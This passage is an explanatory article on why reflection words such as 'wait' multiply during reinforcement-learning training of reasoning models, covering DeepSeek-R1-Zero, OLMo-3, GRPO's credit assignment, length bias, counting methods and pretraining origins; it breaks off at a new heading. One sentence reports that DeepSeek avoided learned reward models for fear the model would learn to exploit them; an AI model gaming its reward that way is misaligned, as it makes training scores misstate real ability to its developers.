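# Why Reflection Words Multiply During Reasoning Training: Reward Bonuses, Length Bias and Pretraining

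## What rises during reasoning training, and what could cause it?

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make them better at mathematics and programming, developers have them write out their working before the answer and train them by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. During this training, reflection markers often become more frequent. These are words or phrases that signal a pause, a check or a change of course, such as "let me verify", "recheck" and, most famously, "wait". The best-known explanation for their rise is that the model has learned to examine its own work, but several rival explanations don't require any new skill.

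### The rise in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

That account concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, asked three human experts to suggest words that signal reflection and merge them into one list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The list is broad, since "but" and "however" appear in any argument. The count of these words rose gradually during training, to between 5 and 7 times its starting level.

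The use of "wait" followed a different pattern. During the run of 10,400 steps, each of which is one update of the model, the word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Guo and colleagues interpret the overall climb as a sign that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long chains of intermediate text. They conclude from the late arrival of "wait" that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages of its development. They call the jump an "aha moment", after an intermediate version of the model that broke off midway through an equation with nested square roots and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Over the same run, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Guo and colleagues attribute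 all of this to the same process, in which a model given the right incentives develops problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it.

The timing of the spike does not by itself show that the model had just discovered something. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues report that response length and performance both jumped at that point. Under the old limit, truncation (cutting off a response that runs too long) would usually stop a very long attempt from reaching an answer and earning its reward. The new limit let such attempts succeed. This change may not have caused the spike, but it made room for longer text at about the time "wait" took off. The 5- to 7-fold figure is also a marker count (the number of words) rather than a marker rate (the number per 1,000 tokens), so longer responses could account for some of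 it.

### How the training works

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which developers make by pretraining a network to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero started, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that base models "are autocomplete". This is a fair description, because they continue a text in the manner of the texts they have seen. If those texts include people who stop and correct themselves, the base model will sometimes do the same. Many developers add a late stage called mid-training, which uses selected data that may include reasoning traces, the written-out thinking of other reasoning models.

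The usual next step is fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. DeepSeek skipped it for R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, a procedure called zero-RL. Guo and colleagues explain that they suspected human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find for itself. Skipping this step makes R1-Zero useful for studying what causes reflection, because nobody showed it examples of reflection between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 is a much worse test case, because DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples whose reasoning deliberately included reflection and verification. Guo and colleagues attribute its vivid reasoning style mainly to heuristics that DeepSeek engineered.

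Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and not on the working that led to it. For a math problem, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is, for R1-Zero and many of its successors, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It goes like this. The model writes a group of responses to one question; DeepSeek used 16. A program grades each of them. GRPO then computes for every response an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

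$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and the denominator is the standard deviation, or spread, of the group's rewards. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends entirely on a response's value relative to other responses to the same prompt. Training therefore does not make a word less likely merely because the model writes it mostly on hard questions, where scores are low.

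GRPO also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier version of itself. In principle, this should also limit changes in vocabulary. The penalty restrained R1-Zero only lightly, because DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the earlier version with the current one every 400 steps.

How the advantage is assigned to individual words matters most for reflection markers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives every token of a response the same advantage when only the outcome earns a reward. As *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) notes, a token then gets the same credit whether it belongs to a pivotal deduction or to stylistic filler. Karpathy objects to this. He told Patel that a model may go down several wrong alleys before it reaches the right answer, and that the training will then encourage the wrong alleys too.

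A word can become more common under this rule even if it is never rewarded directly. Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose also that "wait" occurs once in 3 of the 4 correct responses and once in 3 of the 12 wrong ones. Leaving aside the other terms in the loss, the advantages for "wait" add up to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or roughly +3.5, so the word becomes more likely. The sum is the same whether "wait" helped the model find an error or merely preceded a sentence that would have been right anyway.

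The effect disappears if "wait" occurs in 1 of the 4 correct responses and 3 of the 12 wrong ones, because that is a quarter of each and the pushes cancel. Equal credit for all tokens is therefore not enough to make a word more frequent. The word must also appear in a larger share of correct responses than wrong ones, either because it is useful or by chance in a small sample, or something other than correctness must bias the update towards it.

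Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that it is strange to train a system on outcomes alone and then believe it has learned something about the process. This is a sound warning against inferring skill from vocabulary. But reflection words could still spread because they help, since useful words would also tend to appear in correct answers. An outcome reward reinforces the words in correct answers whether or not they helped, so word counts can't show which explanation is right.

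### Four candidate causes

The most direct cause would be a reflection bonus, an added reward that some training recipes give for writing markers or performing checks. If the bonus causes the rise, removing only the bonus from the recipe should make the rise disappear.

An explicit bonus for reflection cannot explain the rise in reflection words in R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues describe a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. The format part only required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, and one sentence satisfied it as well as a page of self-correction. DeepSeek also avoided neural reward models (trained networks that grade outputs) on reasoning tasks because it feared the model would learn to exploit them. This rules out the possibility that a learned grader gave reflective prose higher scores without anyone noticing. The prompt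 didn't ask for checking either, and only told the model to think before answering.

Length bias in the training loss is a less visible possible cause. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than in a short one. Wrong answers can then grow longer, which leaves room for more markers. This can happen even if nobody intended to encourage reflection, and the added reflection may not help. If length bias is a cause, the same base model trained without the division should end up with fewer markers.

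Another possible cause is that the model may have already learned to write "wait" during pretraining or mid-training. Liu and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-V3-Base writes the word before any reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues offer a reason in the DeepSeek paper. They report that some web pages in the pretraining data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek had not deliberately included, and that the mathematical and code-related content exposed the base model to a good deal of written-out reasoning. This explanation is in tension with the language of self-evolution in the body of the same paper. If inherited habits explain the rise in "wait", a base model that never writes the word should be able to learn to solve problems through reinforcement learning and still never write it.

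The remaining explanation, and the closest to the original interpretation, is that markers spread because they help. The mechanism is quite plausible. A language model continues the text before it, including its own, and after "wait" the most likely continuation is a second look at the previous line. If that second look sometimes corrects an answer, responses with "wait" will score above their group's average, and GRPO will make the word more likely. Preventing the model from writing the word should then lower its accuracy. A correlation between markers and correct answers would not be enough to support this explanation, because the checking might improve accuracy while the word only tends to accompany it. In that case, correct answers would still contain more markers than wrong ones, and the markers would still multiply, but a model that could not write "wait" would check its work in other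 words and lose little accuracy.

### Source and amplification

These four causes bear on two separate questions: how the marker got into the model (its source) and why it then became more frequent (its amplification). In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined both questions by tracing "wait" through the training histories of open models. One of these models, OLMo-3, has public checkpoints from each stage of its training. The word is almost absent after the main stage of pretraining, becomes common during mid-training, and multiplies when reinforcement learning is applied to the finished base model. In OLMo-3, then, training data can explain the source of the word and reinforcement learning can explain its amplification.

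Habits in the base model could explain where reflection words come from, while length bias and selection for usefulness could explain why their number grows. A reflection bonus would also mostly explain the growth, because a reward can only reinforce what the model has already produced in some attempt. Much of the argument over the "aha moment" confuses these two questions. Finding "wait" in a base model's output counts against the idea that reinforcement learning invented the word, but it does not explain why the count of reflective words later rises 5- to 7-fold. A flaw in the loss might explain that rise, but not the word's origin.

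Although "wait" was reportedly almost absent early in R1-Zero's training, the model could still have inherited it from pretraining. Kambhampati told Science News that a question yields no learning signal when every attempt at it fails. Similarly, GRPO cannot promote a word that never appears, but even a rare word is likely to appear in a run this large. Each step of the R1-Zero run used 512 responses, or about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. A word that the base model wrote in only one response out of ten thousand would have appeared in about 500 of them even if its frequency had never changed. An inherited word can therefore be so rare at the start that its later rise makes it look as if it originated in reasoning training.

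## How much of the rise is only longer text or a different way of counting?

Reasoning training usually makes responses longer, and longer text contains more of almost every word. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* that several groups reported "aha moments" in small models within days of R1-Zero's release, typically together with longer responses. To explain why reflection words multiply, it helps to first know how much of the increase would remain if length, word list and sampling settings stayed fixed.

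### Splitting a count into length and rate

The marker count of a response is its length multiplied by its marker rate:

$$\text{marker count} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{1000} \times \text{marker rate}$$

If responses double in length and the rate stays flat, the count doubles, even though the model is no more likely to write "wait" at any given point. Growth in the count is therefore growth in length multiplied by growth in rate.

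Kou and colleagues compare OLMo-3's responses to one problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It is the first problem in the set that the model solved before reinforcement learning, at step 700 and at the end. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, and the final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764. The count grew 3.6-fold while length grew about 1.3-fold, so most of this rise does not come from longer text. The rate grew about 2.8-fold, from 4.6 to 13.0 per 1,000 tokens. At step 700 the response was slightly shorter than the base model's, at 2,022 tokens, but used "wait" 16 times. One problem is weak evidence, but the rate rose by a similar factor across all of MATH-500, from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens.

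Even a rate depends on what counts as one marker. The final response in this example contains nine chains such as "Wait, wait". If each chain is a pair and counts as one marker, the 36 markers become 27, and the rate rises 2.1-fold instead of 2.8-fold. *REA-RL* (2025), a method for shortening reasoning, divides the number of markers by the number of tokens and counts a tight cluster of markers as one.

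The size of the rise also depends on whether the word is counted per token or per sentence. At step 400 of the OLMo-3 run, "wait" had become 1.58 times as frequent per token but only 1.43 times as frequent per sentence. The model was writing shorter sentences by then, so 1,000 tokens contained more sentence openings, where "wait" nearly always appears.

### What R1-Zero's five- to sevenfold rise means

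It is hard to establish how much of the rise in DeepSeek's count comes from longer responses, because *DeepSeek-R1* plots response length but describes it in the text only as "hundreds to thousands of tokens". The count rose 5- to 7-fold, so if responses grew by the same factor, the number of reflection words per token didn't change. That rate roughly doubled if responses grew from 900 to 2,700 tokens, but fell by 30% to 50% if they grew from 800 to 8,000.

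A measurement of the finished model makes a flat or falling rate more likely. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on abstract grid puzzles, found that R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle on average. These puzzles are not the questions R1-Zero trained on, so the comparison is rough. But if its responses to training questions ended up about as long, even a sevenfold rise in the count would imply a higher rate only if those responses had started above 1,570 tokens, which is more than "hundreds". Longer responses may therefore account for the entire rise in the combined count of DeepSeek's ten words.

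Longer text alone cannot explain the rise of "wait". DeepSeek describes the word as nearly absent early in training, so it would still be rare in a text ten times longer. The higher length limit at step 8,200 could at most double the length of an unchanged model's responses. Unless the added text used "wait" unusually often, the count could more than double only if the model's habits changed. R1-Zero may therefore have used the listed words as a whole at a steady or falling rate while shifting towards "wait".

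### Counting responses instead of words

Some researchers count the responses that contain at least one marker instead of counting the markers themselves. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, rewarding only correct answers. They classed a response as a "reflection response" if it contained any of five patterns.

This measure does not remove the effect of length either. Suppose that markers fall at random in the text at an average rate of $\lambda$ per 1,000 tokens. A response of $L$ tokens then contains at least one with probability

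$$1 - e^{-\lambda L/1000}$$

At half a marker per 1,000 tokens, the chance that a response contains at least one marker is 22% at 500 tokens and 63% at 2,000. The share of responses counted as "reflective" can therefore nearly triple just because responses get longer, with no change in the rate.

Hu and colleagues also found that correct reflection responses were longer than the average response throughout training, which they interpret as reflection using extra thinking time to reach correct answers. That may be so, but if markers were scattered at random, responses containing them would also be longer than average, because a longer response has more chances to contain one. In an equal mixture of the 500- and 2,000-token responses above, the average length is 1,250 tokens, but those with a marker average about 1,610.

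*Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (Ma, Chern and colleagues, 2025) leaves the direction of cause just as unclear. Ma and colleagues trained two models, both of which take images and text, on each of two sets of problems, with three runs per combination. In every experiment, the share of responses with reflection words correlated strongly with response length. They suggest that reflection contributes substantially to the changes in length, but longer responses would produce the same correlation because a longer text has more chances to include a reflection word.

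Responses can lengthen for other reasons. Liu and colleagues trace some of the growth to GRPO's loss. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model, and responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model already answered perfectly. Those questions seem unlikely to have needed more and more checking.

### Which words are on the list

Whether reflection words increase at all can depend on which words are counted. Besides DeepSeek's ten words and Hu and colleagues' five patterns, there is an influential list in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied one simple zero-RL recipe to ten base models from several families.

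| Source | Words and phrases | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | wait, mistake, however, but, retry, error, verify, wrong, evaluate, check | total count |
| Hu and colleagues | wait, recheck, retry, alternatively, however | responses with at least one |
| Zeng and colleagues | recheck, rethink, try again, wait, alternatively, retry, however | proportion of keywords in responses |

Only "wait", "retry" and "however" are on all three lists. Ma and colleagues use 15 expressions, including "verify", "yet" and "re-examine" but not "however". In their study, "verify" spiked early and then fluctuated in Qwen2-VL, while "re-evaluate" and "re-examine" rose steadily in its successor, Qwen2.5-VL. None of these three words is on Hu and colleagues' list, so counts based on that list would have missed the changes.

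Kou and colleagues measured how often DeepSeek's ten words appear per 1,000 tokens in OLMo-3's output. In the zero-RL run, the combined rate rose 1.9-fold, from 13.7 to 25.8, while the rate of "wait" alone rose about 2.5-fold. In OLMo-3 Think, a sister model that was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, the combined rate barely moved (11.4 to 11.6), while "wait" rose by about a sixth, from 3.9 to 4.5. Whether that model shows a clear increase therefore depends on which words are counted.

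The word "however" causes the opposite problem. It can introduce a correction, but in mathematics it often introduces a condition, as in "However, x must be positive." Kou and colleagues trained three models from Qwen2.5-Math bases with GRPO, and accuracy rose from below 20% to about 75%. In the final models' output, "however" made up between 99.6% and 100% of the sentence openings that matched the study's own broad list of markers. All three lists in the table would find reflection markers in this output, although it never contained "wait" and no sentence began with "hmm" or "let me check".

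This casts doubt on part of the evidence from Open-Reasoner-Zero. Hu and colleagues report that reward, response length and the length of correct reflection responses all accelerated around step 680, and that reflection looked more pronounced in the outputs they read from after that point. But Kou and colleagues found only 4 uses of "wait" in about 2.4 million tokens sampled from the finished 32-billion-parameter model, and none in the samples from the 7-billion-parameter version. The models may well have been checking their work more, but they hardly ever used "wait", the word R1-Zero is known for, when they did so.

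Including a comma in the search pattern can change the measured rise. In the OLMo-3 run, the share of "wait" written in the form "Wait," fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, as the model increasingly wrote phrases like "Wait no". Multiplying these shares by the word's overall rates gives about 4.4 uses of "Wait," per 1,000 tokens at the start and about 4.7 at the end. A search for that exact string would have found almost no rise, although the word became 2.5 times as frequent. Hu and colleagues' pattern for the word includes the comma.

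A match may also not be a reflection marker, as when someone in a word problem has to wait for a train. Ten annotators with PhD-level training examined 27 instances of "wait" from OLMo-3's main pretraining stage and judged only 2 to be reflective. After mid-training, when the word had become common, they judged 15 of 27 to be reflective. A rise in the raw count can therefore understate the growth of the reflective use, because most of the early instances weren't reflective.

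### Keywords against judged behaviour

One alternative is to have a language model label the behaviours in each response. Zeng and colleagues compared this method with keyword tracking on DeepSeek-Math-7B, an older model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify four behaviours: backtracking, verification, splitting a problem into subgoals, and working through cases. The keywords stayed rare and varied little throughout training, while the labelled behaviours increased markedly. Verification and working through cases became about three to four times as common.

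To find out why the methods gave different results, Zeng and colleagues read the labelled responses by hand. Many contained checking but none of the keywords. One response recalculated a dot product before finding an angle, and another introduced its checks with "Let's check", which is not on their list, although "check" is one of the ten words on DeepSeek's. However, one response they present as free of the keywords contains "try again", which is on their list, so the gap between the methods may be somewhat smaller than they suggest.

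Length also complicates this comparison, because the model's responses grew from about 300 to over 1,200 tokens, which gave every behaviour more chances to appear at least once. The flat keyword line is ambiguous too. If it shows the share of responses that contain a keyword, the rate per token must have fallen sharply. If it shows keywords as a share of all words, the rate stayed flat and the count roughly quadrupled.

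Some of the increase in behaviours may also come from the model learning to answer, rather than from a growing habit of reflection. Before training, it sometimes didn't attempt the problem, so it had no solution to verify. Its response to the angle question, for example, began with a question about what "the set of points" meant. Still, the comparison shows that checking can become more common without the expected words. In most of the Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues found longer responses without more self-reflection.

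Automated labels bring their own errors, which can even reverse a trend. Kou and colleagues tested two language models as judges on 60 sentences from OLMo-3, taken from before reinforcement learning and from late in the run. The ten annotators labelled the same sentences without seeing the judges' answers and agreed on each label through discussion. The question was whether a sentence revised something, for example by changing a value or restarting a derivation. After weighting to correct for how they had selected the sentences, the results were:

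| Labels | Revisions before training | Revisions late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge was close to the panel on the late sentences but counted far too many revisions in the early ones, which made a steep rise look like a fall by half. An error of the same proportion at both points would not have changed the trend's direction. The problem was hard to detect from the judge's overall agreement with the panel, which was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, not far below the second judge's 0.71.

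With only 60 sentences, the size of the human trend is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the late figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The audit doesn't refute Zeng and colleagues, who used a different judge and different categories. But their manual reading concerned behaviours that GPT-4o had already flagged, so it can show what the keywords missed but not whether GPT-4o was as reliable on the model's often incoherent early text as on its orderly later solutions.

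### Temperature and truncation

The settings used to produce the text also affect the count. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely ones. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p$ at temperature 1 gets a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If "wait" is twice as likely as the only other possible token at temperature 1.0, it is about 3.2 times as likely at 0.6.

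For OLMo-3, the measured rise depends heavily on this setting. At a temperature of 1.0, the final checkpoint (saved version of the model) writes "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, it writes the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, or once every 13 tokens. The base model's rate barely changes, from 4.9 at the higher temperature to 5.1 at the lower. The same training run thus appears to make the word 2.5 times as frequent when measured at 1.0 and 15 times as frequent at 0.6.

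One reflection word in every 13 tokens suggests that some responses are stuck in loops. At a temperature of 0.6, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses reach the 8,192-token limit, compared with 17.8% of the base model's. DeepSeek also found more repetition in long reasoning when a model always picks the most likely token. At step 400, Kou and colleagues got nearly the same rise with that method (1.55-fold) as with random sampling (1.58-fold), so the distortion seems to appear only later in the run.

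A few responses stuck in a loop can account for most of the overall marker rate. If nine responses of 1,000 tokens contain 5 markers each, and a tenth repeats "wait" every ten tokens until it reaches the 8,192-token limit, the rate for all ten together is about 50 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5 for the nine that finished.

Leaving out unfinished responses can therefore reverse the trend, as it does for DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues found that the rate of "wait" fell from 5.04 to 4.15 per 1,000 tokens across all responses, but rose from 3.65 to 4.07 among finished ones. The second comparison is probably the better guide to ordinary reasoning, but it excludes the longest attempts, which are often at the hardest problems.

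Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses cut off at the length limit and the average length of those that ended normally. For most of their models, fewer than 5% of responses were cut off, and the rest grew steadily longer. Many of Mistral-7B's responses were cut off, and when the researchers read them, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. If they had measured only average length, this text would have looked like growth in reasoning.

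### What a count must report to bear on cause

Separating length from rate helps distinguish the candidate causes, because they affect the two differently. A bias towards long responses raises the count mainly through length. A reward for each marker, or selection for markers that help, can raise the rate even if responses stay the same length. The separation is imperfect because models may do more checking after they reach a first answer, which would give longer responses a higher rate too. Still, a cause that only lengthened the text could account for the whole rise in DeepSeek's ten words, but not for the OLMo-3 example, where the rate rose 2.8-fold and length rose 1.3-fold.

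A useful report therefore gives response length and the rate of reflection words separately for the starting and trained models, using the same problems, prompt, temperature and length limit. It reports each word separately, so that a rise in "however" isn't mistaken for a rise in "wait". It also states how many responses were unfinished and the rate without them. If the claim is about checking rather than vocabulary, people also need to label text from the start and end of training without knowing which it came from.

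## Do models write reflection markers before reinforcement learning begins?

Base models write reflection markers before any reinforcement learning, though most do so rarely. Older base models such as Qwen2.5 almost never write "wait", but the word is common in the output of several newer ones whose developers added reasoning data before reinforcement learning began. Researchers can seem to disagree about whether a base model reflects when only some of them count "wait" as a marker.

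### Reflection at "epoch 0"

In February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues made an early case for the pretraining explanation. They argued in a pilot study that the "aha moment" appears at "epoch 0", before the first pass through the reinforcement learning data. They based this on text that base models wrote without further training.

Liu and colleagues tested six base models: three from the Qwen2.5 family, Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, spread evenly across its five difficulty levels. A base model may not answer a question unless the prompt makes an answer the natural continuation, so they tried two prompt templates on each model and kept the one it followed better. The first was R1-Zero's, and the second, from an early replication called SimpleRL-Zero,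 asks for step-by-step reasoning in Qwen's chat format. Each model then answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, giving 40,000 responses per model.

All the models except Llama produced some self-reflection, and they did so on more questions at higher temperatures. The Qwen2.5 models produced the most, using words such as "rethink", "recheck" and "try again". DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". Liu and colleagues suspect these differences come from the pretraining data. They left "wait" out of their list because they thought it might come from hallucinated text rather than reflection.

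They also gave the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a question that SimpleRL-Zero's developers had used to illustrate self-correction after training, and it corrected itself too. A transcript of self-correction from the end of a training run is therefore weak evidence that training created the behaviour, unless someone has also sampled the base model on the same question.

Much of this early reflection did not help. Liu and colleagues describe four patterns in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses. The model sometimes confirmed a correct answer or corrected a wrong one, but it also changed correct answers to wrong ones (in one case replacing x = 12 with x = 4) or kept reconsidering without ever reaching an answer. Liu and colleagues call the last two patterns "superficial self-reflection". In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflection keywords appeared in incorrect responses at every temperature, and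 they conclude that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection.

That count is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems, because the model got most problems wrong anyway. In their later tests, it solved 33% of MATH-500 with the Qwen template. If two thirds of all responses are wrong, about two thirds of the markers will appear in wrong responses even if reflection makes no difference. It is more useful to compare the share of correct responses that contain a marker with the share of wrong responses that do.

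### The model that R1-Zero started from

The pilot study's six models did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. Qwen2.5 may also be an unusual base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template, and they suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined to answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, so they considered it a nearly pure base model.

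They ran the 685-billion-parameter model themselves on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template, then searched the responses for 15 words and phrases that suggest reflection, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "go over the steps". They again excluded "wait", along with "try again", because both had produced many false matches. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read each response, which could recognise reflection that used none of the listed words.

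Both methods made mistakes. The list matched a response that planned to increase a number and "check again", which describes a search, not doubt. GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that only moved from 496 to the next multiple of 4. Liu and colleagues combined the methods so that each could filter out the other's errors. They counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of its eight responses did.

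By this measure, DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one response, the model wrote "Aha!" when it found a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it interrupted its answer with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Stage directions between asterisks are more typical of online chat than of mathematics textbooks, which suggests that some of the model's reflective language came from ordinary web text, although the pretraining data also contained answers by OpenAI's models.

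This shows that the base model could write "wait", but not how often it did, because the count excluded that word. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions, but its responses were also about eight times as long. Its correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for the base model, and its incorrect ones averaged 8,206, compared with 1,039. If responses grew that much during training, the added length would be enough to explain the whole rise in the ten words DeepSeek counted.

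### Correcting planted errors

Markers are only one sign of reflection, and a base model might be able to notice an error without tending to write a marker when it does. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested this ability in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They gave models a question and reasoning that led to a wrong answer, then measured whether the models still reached the right one.

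For arithmetic word problems, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 turn a correct solution into a short program, introduce an error and translate the program back into prose. The error might be a wrong starting quantity, a missing step or a pointless division at the end. They built similar tests for logic puzzles, code and trivia. Each piece of faulty reasoning ended with "Wait,". In a second version, the faulty reasoning was the tested model's own earlier attempt.

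The models were 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3, in three sizes. All came from the main stage of pretraining. The earliest had trained on only 38 billion tokens, about 1% of that stage for the 7-billion-parameter model. Testing each checkpoint on six datasets gave 240 combinations. The models recovered from someone else's errors at least once in 231 combinations, and from their own at least once in 154. After the supplied "Wait," one checkpoint wrote "we forgot the cow!" and corrected its total.

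Reflecting "at least once" is a weak test because the version built from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, has 9,070 items. Shah and colleagues also count any correct answer as reflection, even if the response never mentions a mistake, so a lucky guess would count. The trend over pretraining is better evidence. On the GSM8K version, the share of responses that openly acknowledged an error had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the computing power used for pretraining. A language model labeled these responses. Compared with human labels, it missed between 24% and 39% of the acknowledgments, but at least 95% of those it flagged were correct.

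When the errors were the models' own, open acknowledgement of them on GSM8K again rose with pretraining (a correlation of 0.75), but accuracy in correcting them hardly did (0.26). These questions were hard by design, because Shah and colleagues kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly.

To find out what "Wait," contributed, the team compared three endings on the planted-error problems: no added text, "Wait," alone, and "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with no added text, the models recovered more often as pretraining went on, usually without mentioning the error. The full admission raised accuracy greatly. Accuracy after "Wait," alone fell in between, and a simple mixture described it well:

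$$\text{acc}_{\text{wait}} = e \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e) \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{none}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of responses that acknowledge an error after "Wait,". The other two terms are the accuracy after the full admission and the accuracy with no added text and no mention of an error. Suppose these are 60% and 20%. If $e$ is 40%, accuracy should be 36%. If later pretraining raises $e$ to 80%, accuracy should be 52%, even though the added word is still "Wait,".

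So "wait" helps to the extent that the model has learned to follow it with an admission of error. All the reasoning in the experiment was faulty, so "I made a mistake" was always true, and the experiment cannot show how often "wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct solution. The researchers also typed "wait" themselves, so the models did not have to produce it.

### How often base models reflect unprompted

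Without such help, reflection can be very rare. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, searched Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to MATH-500 for 17 expressions, this time including "wait". About 0.6% of the responses contained at least one. A version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces used them in almost every response.

The two models also used different markers. In the fine-tuned model, "wait" made up about 97% of the detected markers. The base model's example is step 8 of a numbered list, which is to "Reconsider" how two kinds of sequence are related. It reads like a heading in a worked solution, without the interruptions that made R1-Zero's transcripts famous.

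Zhu and colleagues then took the fine-tuned model's reasoning, cut it off just before a reflection marker, and let the base model continue. The base model wrote a marker in 18.6% of cases, about 31 times as often as before. They conclude that pretraining had given the base model a hidden capacity for reflection.

The borrowed reasoning was chatty, with openings such as "Okay, so I need to", so some of the increase could come from imitating that style rather than from recognising that a check was due. The two explanations predict different behaviour at points in the same traces where the fine-tuned model continued without reflecting, because a model that only copied the style would write markers there too.

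Larger models also seem able to perform parts of reflective reasoning before reinforcement learning. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning to produce STILL-3-Zero-32B. They conclude that base models can already perform individual reasoning actions after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning combines these into a deliberate process. For some experiments on smaller models, they wrote a longer prompt with detailed instructions on how to reason, so the markers at the start of training in those experiments may come from the instructions as well as from pretraining.

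### When "wait" entered OLMo-3

Finding a word in a finished base model does not reveal when the model picked it up. OLMo-3's public checkpoints do, and Kou and colleagues sampled two answers to each MATH-500 problem from several of them. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining, step 141,000 | 0.04 | 0.0% |
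| Main pretraining, step 707,000 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| Main pretraining, step 1,410,000 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |

The word occurred about once in 25,000 tokens throughout the main stage of OLMo-3's training, and once in 250 tokens after mid-training. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo-3, added reasoning traces to the data during mid-training.

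After mid-training, 88.6% of the uses of "wait" opened a sentence, and this share was nearly the same in the finished base model. The model seems more likely to have copied this use from text than to have worked it out by itself, because the word appeared suddenly and in a fixed position. If the model had worked it out, the word's position might have settled gradually.

The model's improvement at mathematics also confounds the comparison in the table. Before mid-training, the model solved almost none of the problems, and it may not have been writing solutions in which anyone would stop to reconsider. After mid-training, it solved over a third of them. Perhaps it began writing "wait" because it had become better at mathematics, regardless of what the data contained. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that they can trace the word to a stage of training but not to particular examples. A cleaner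 test would repeat OLMo-3's mid-training with the reasoning traces removed.

### Comparing base models

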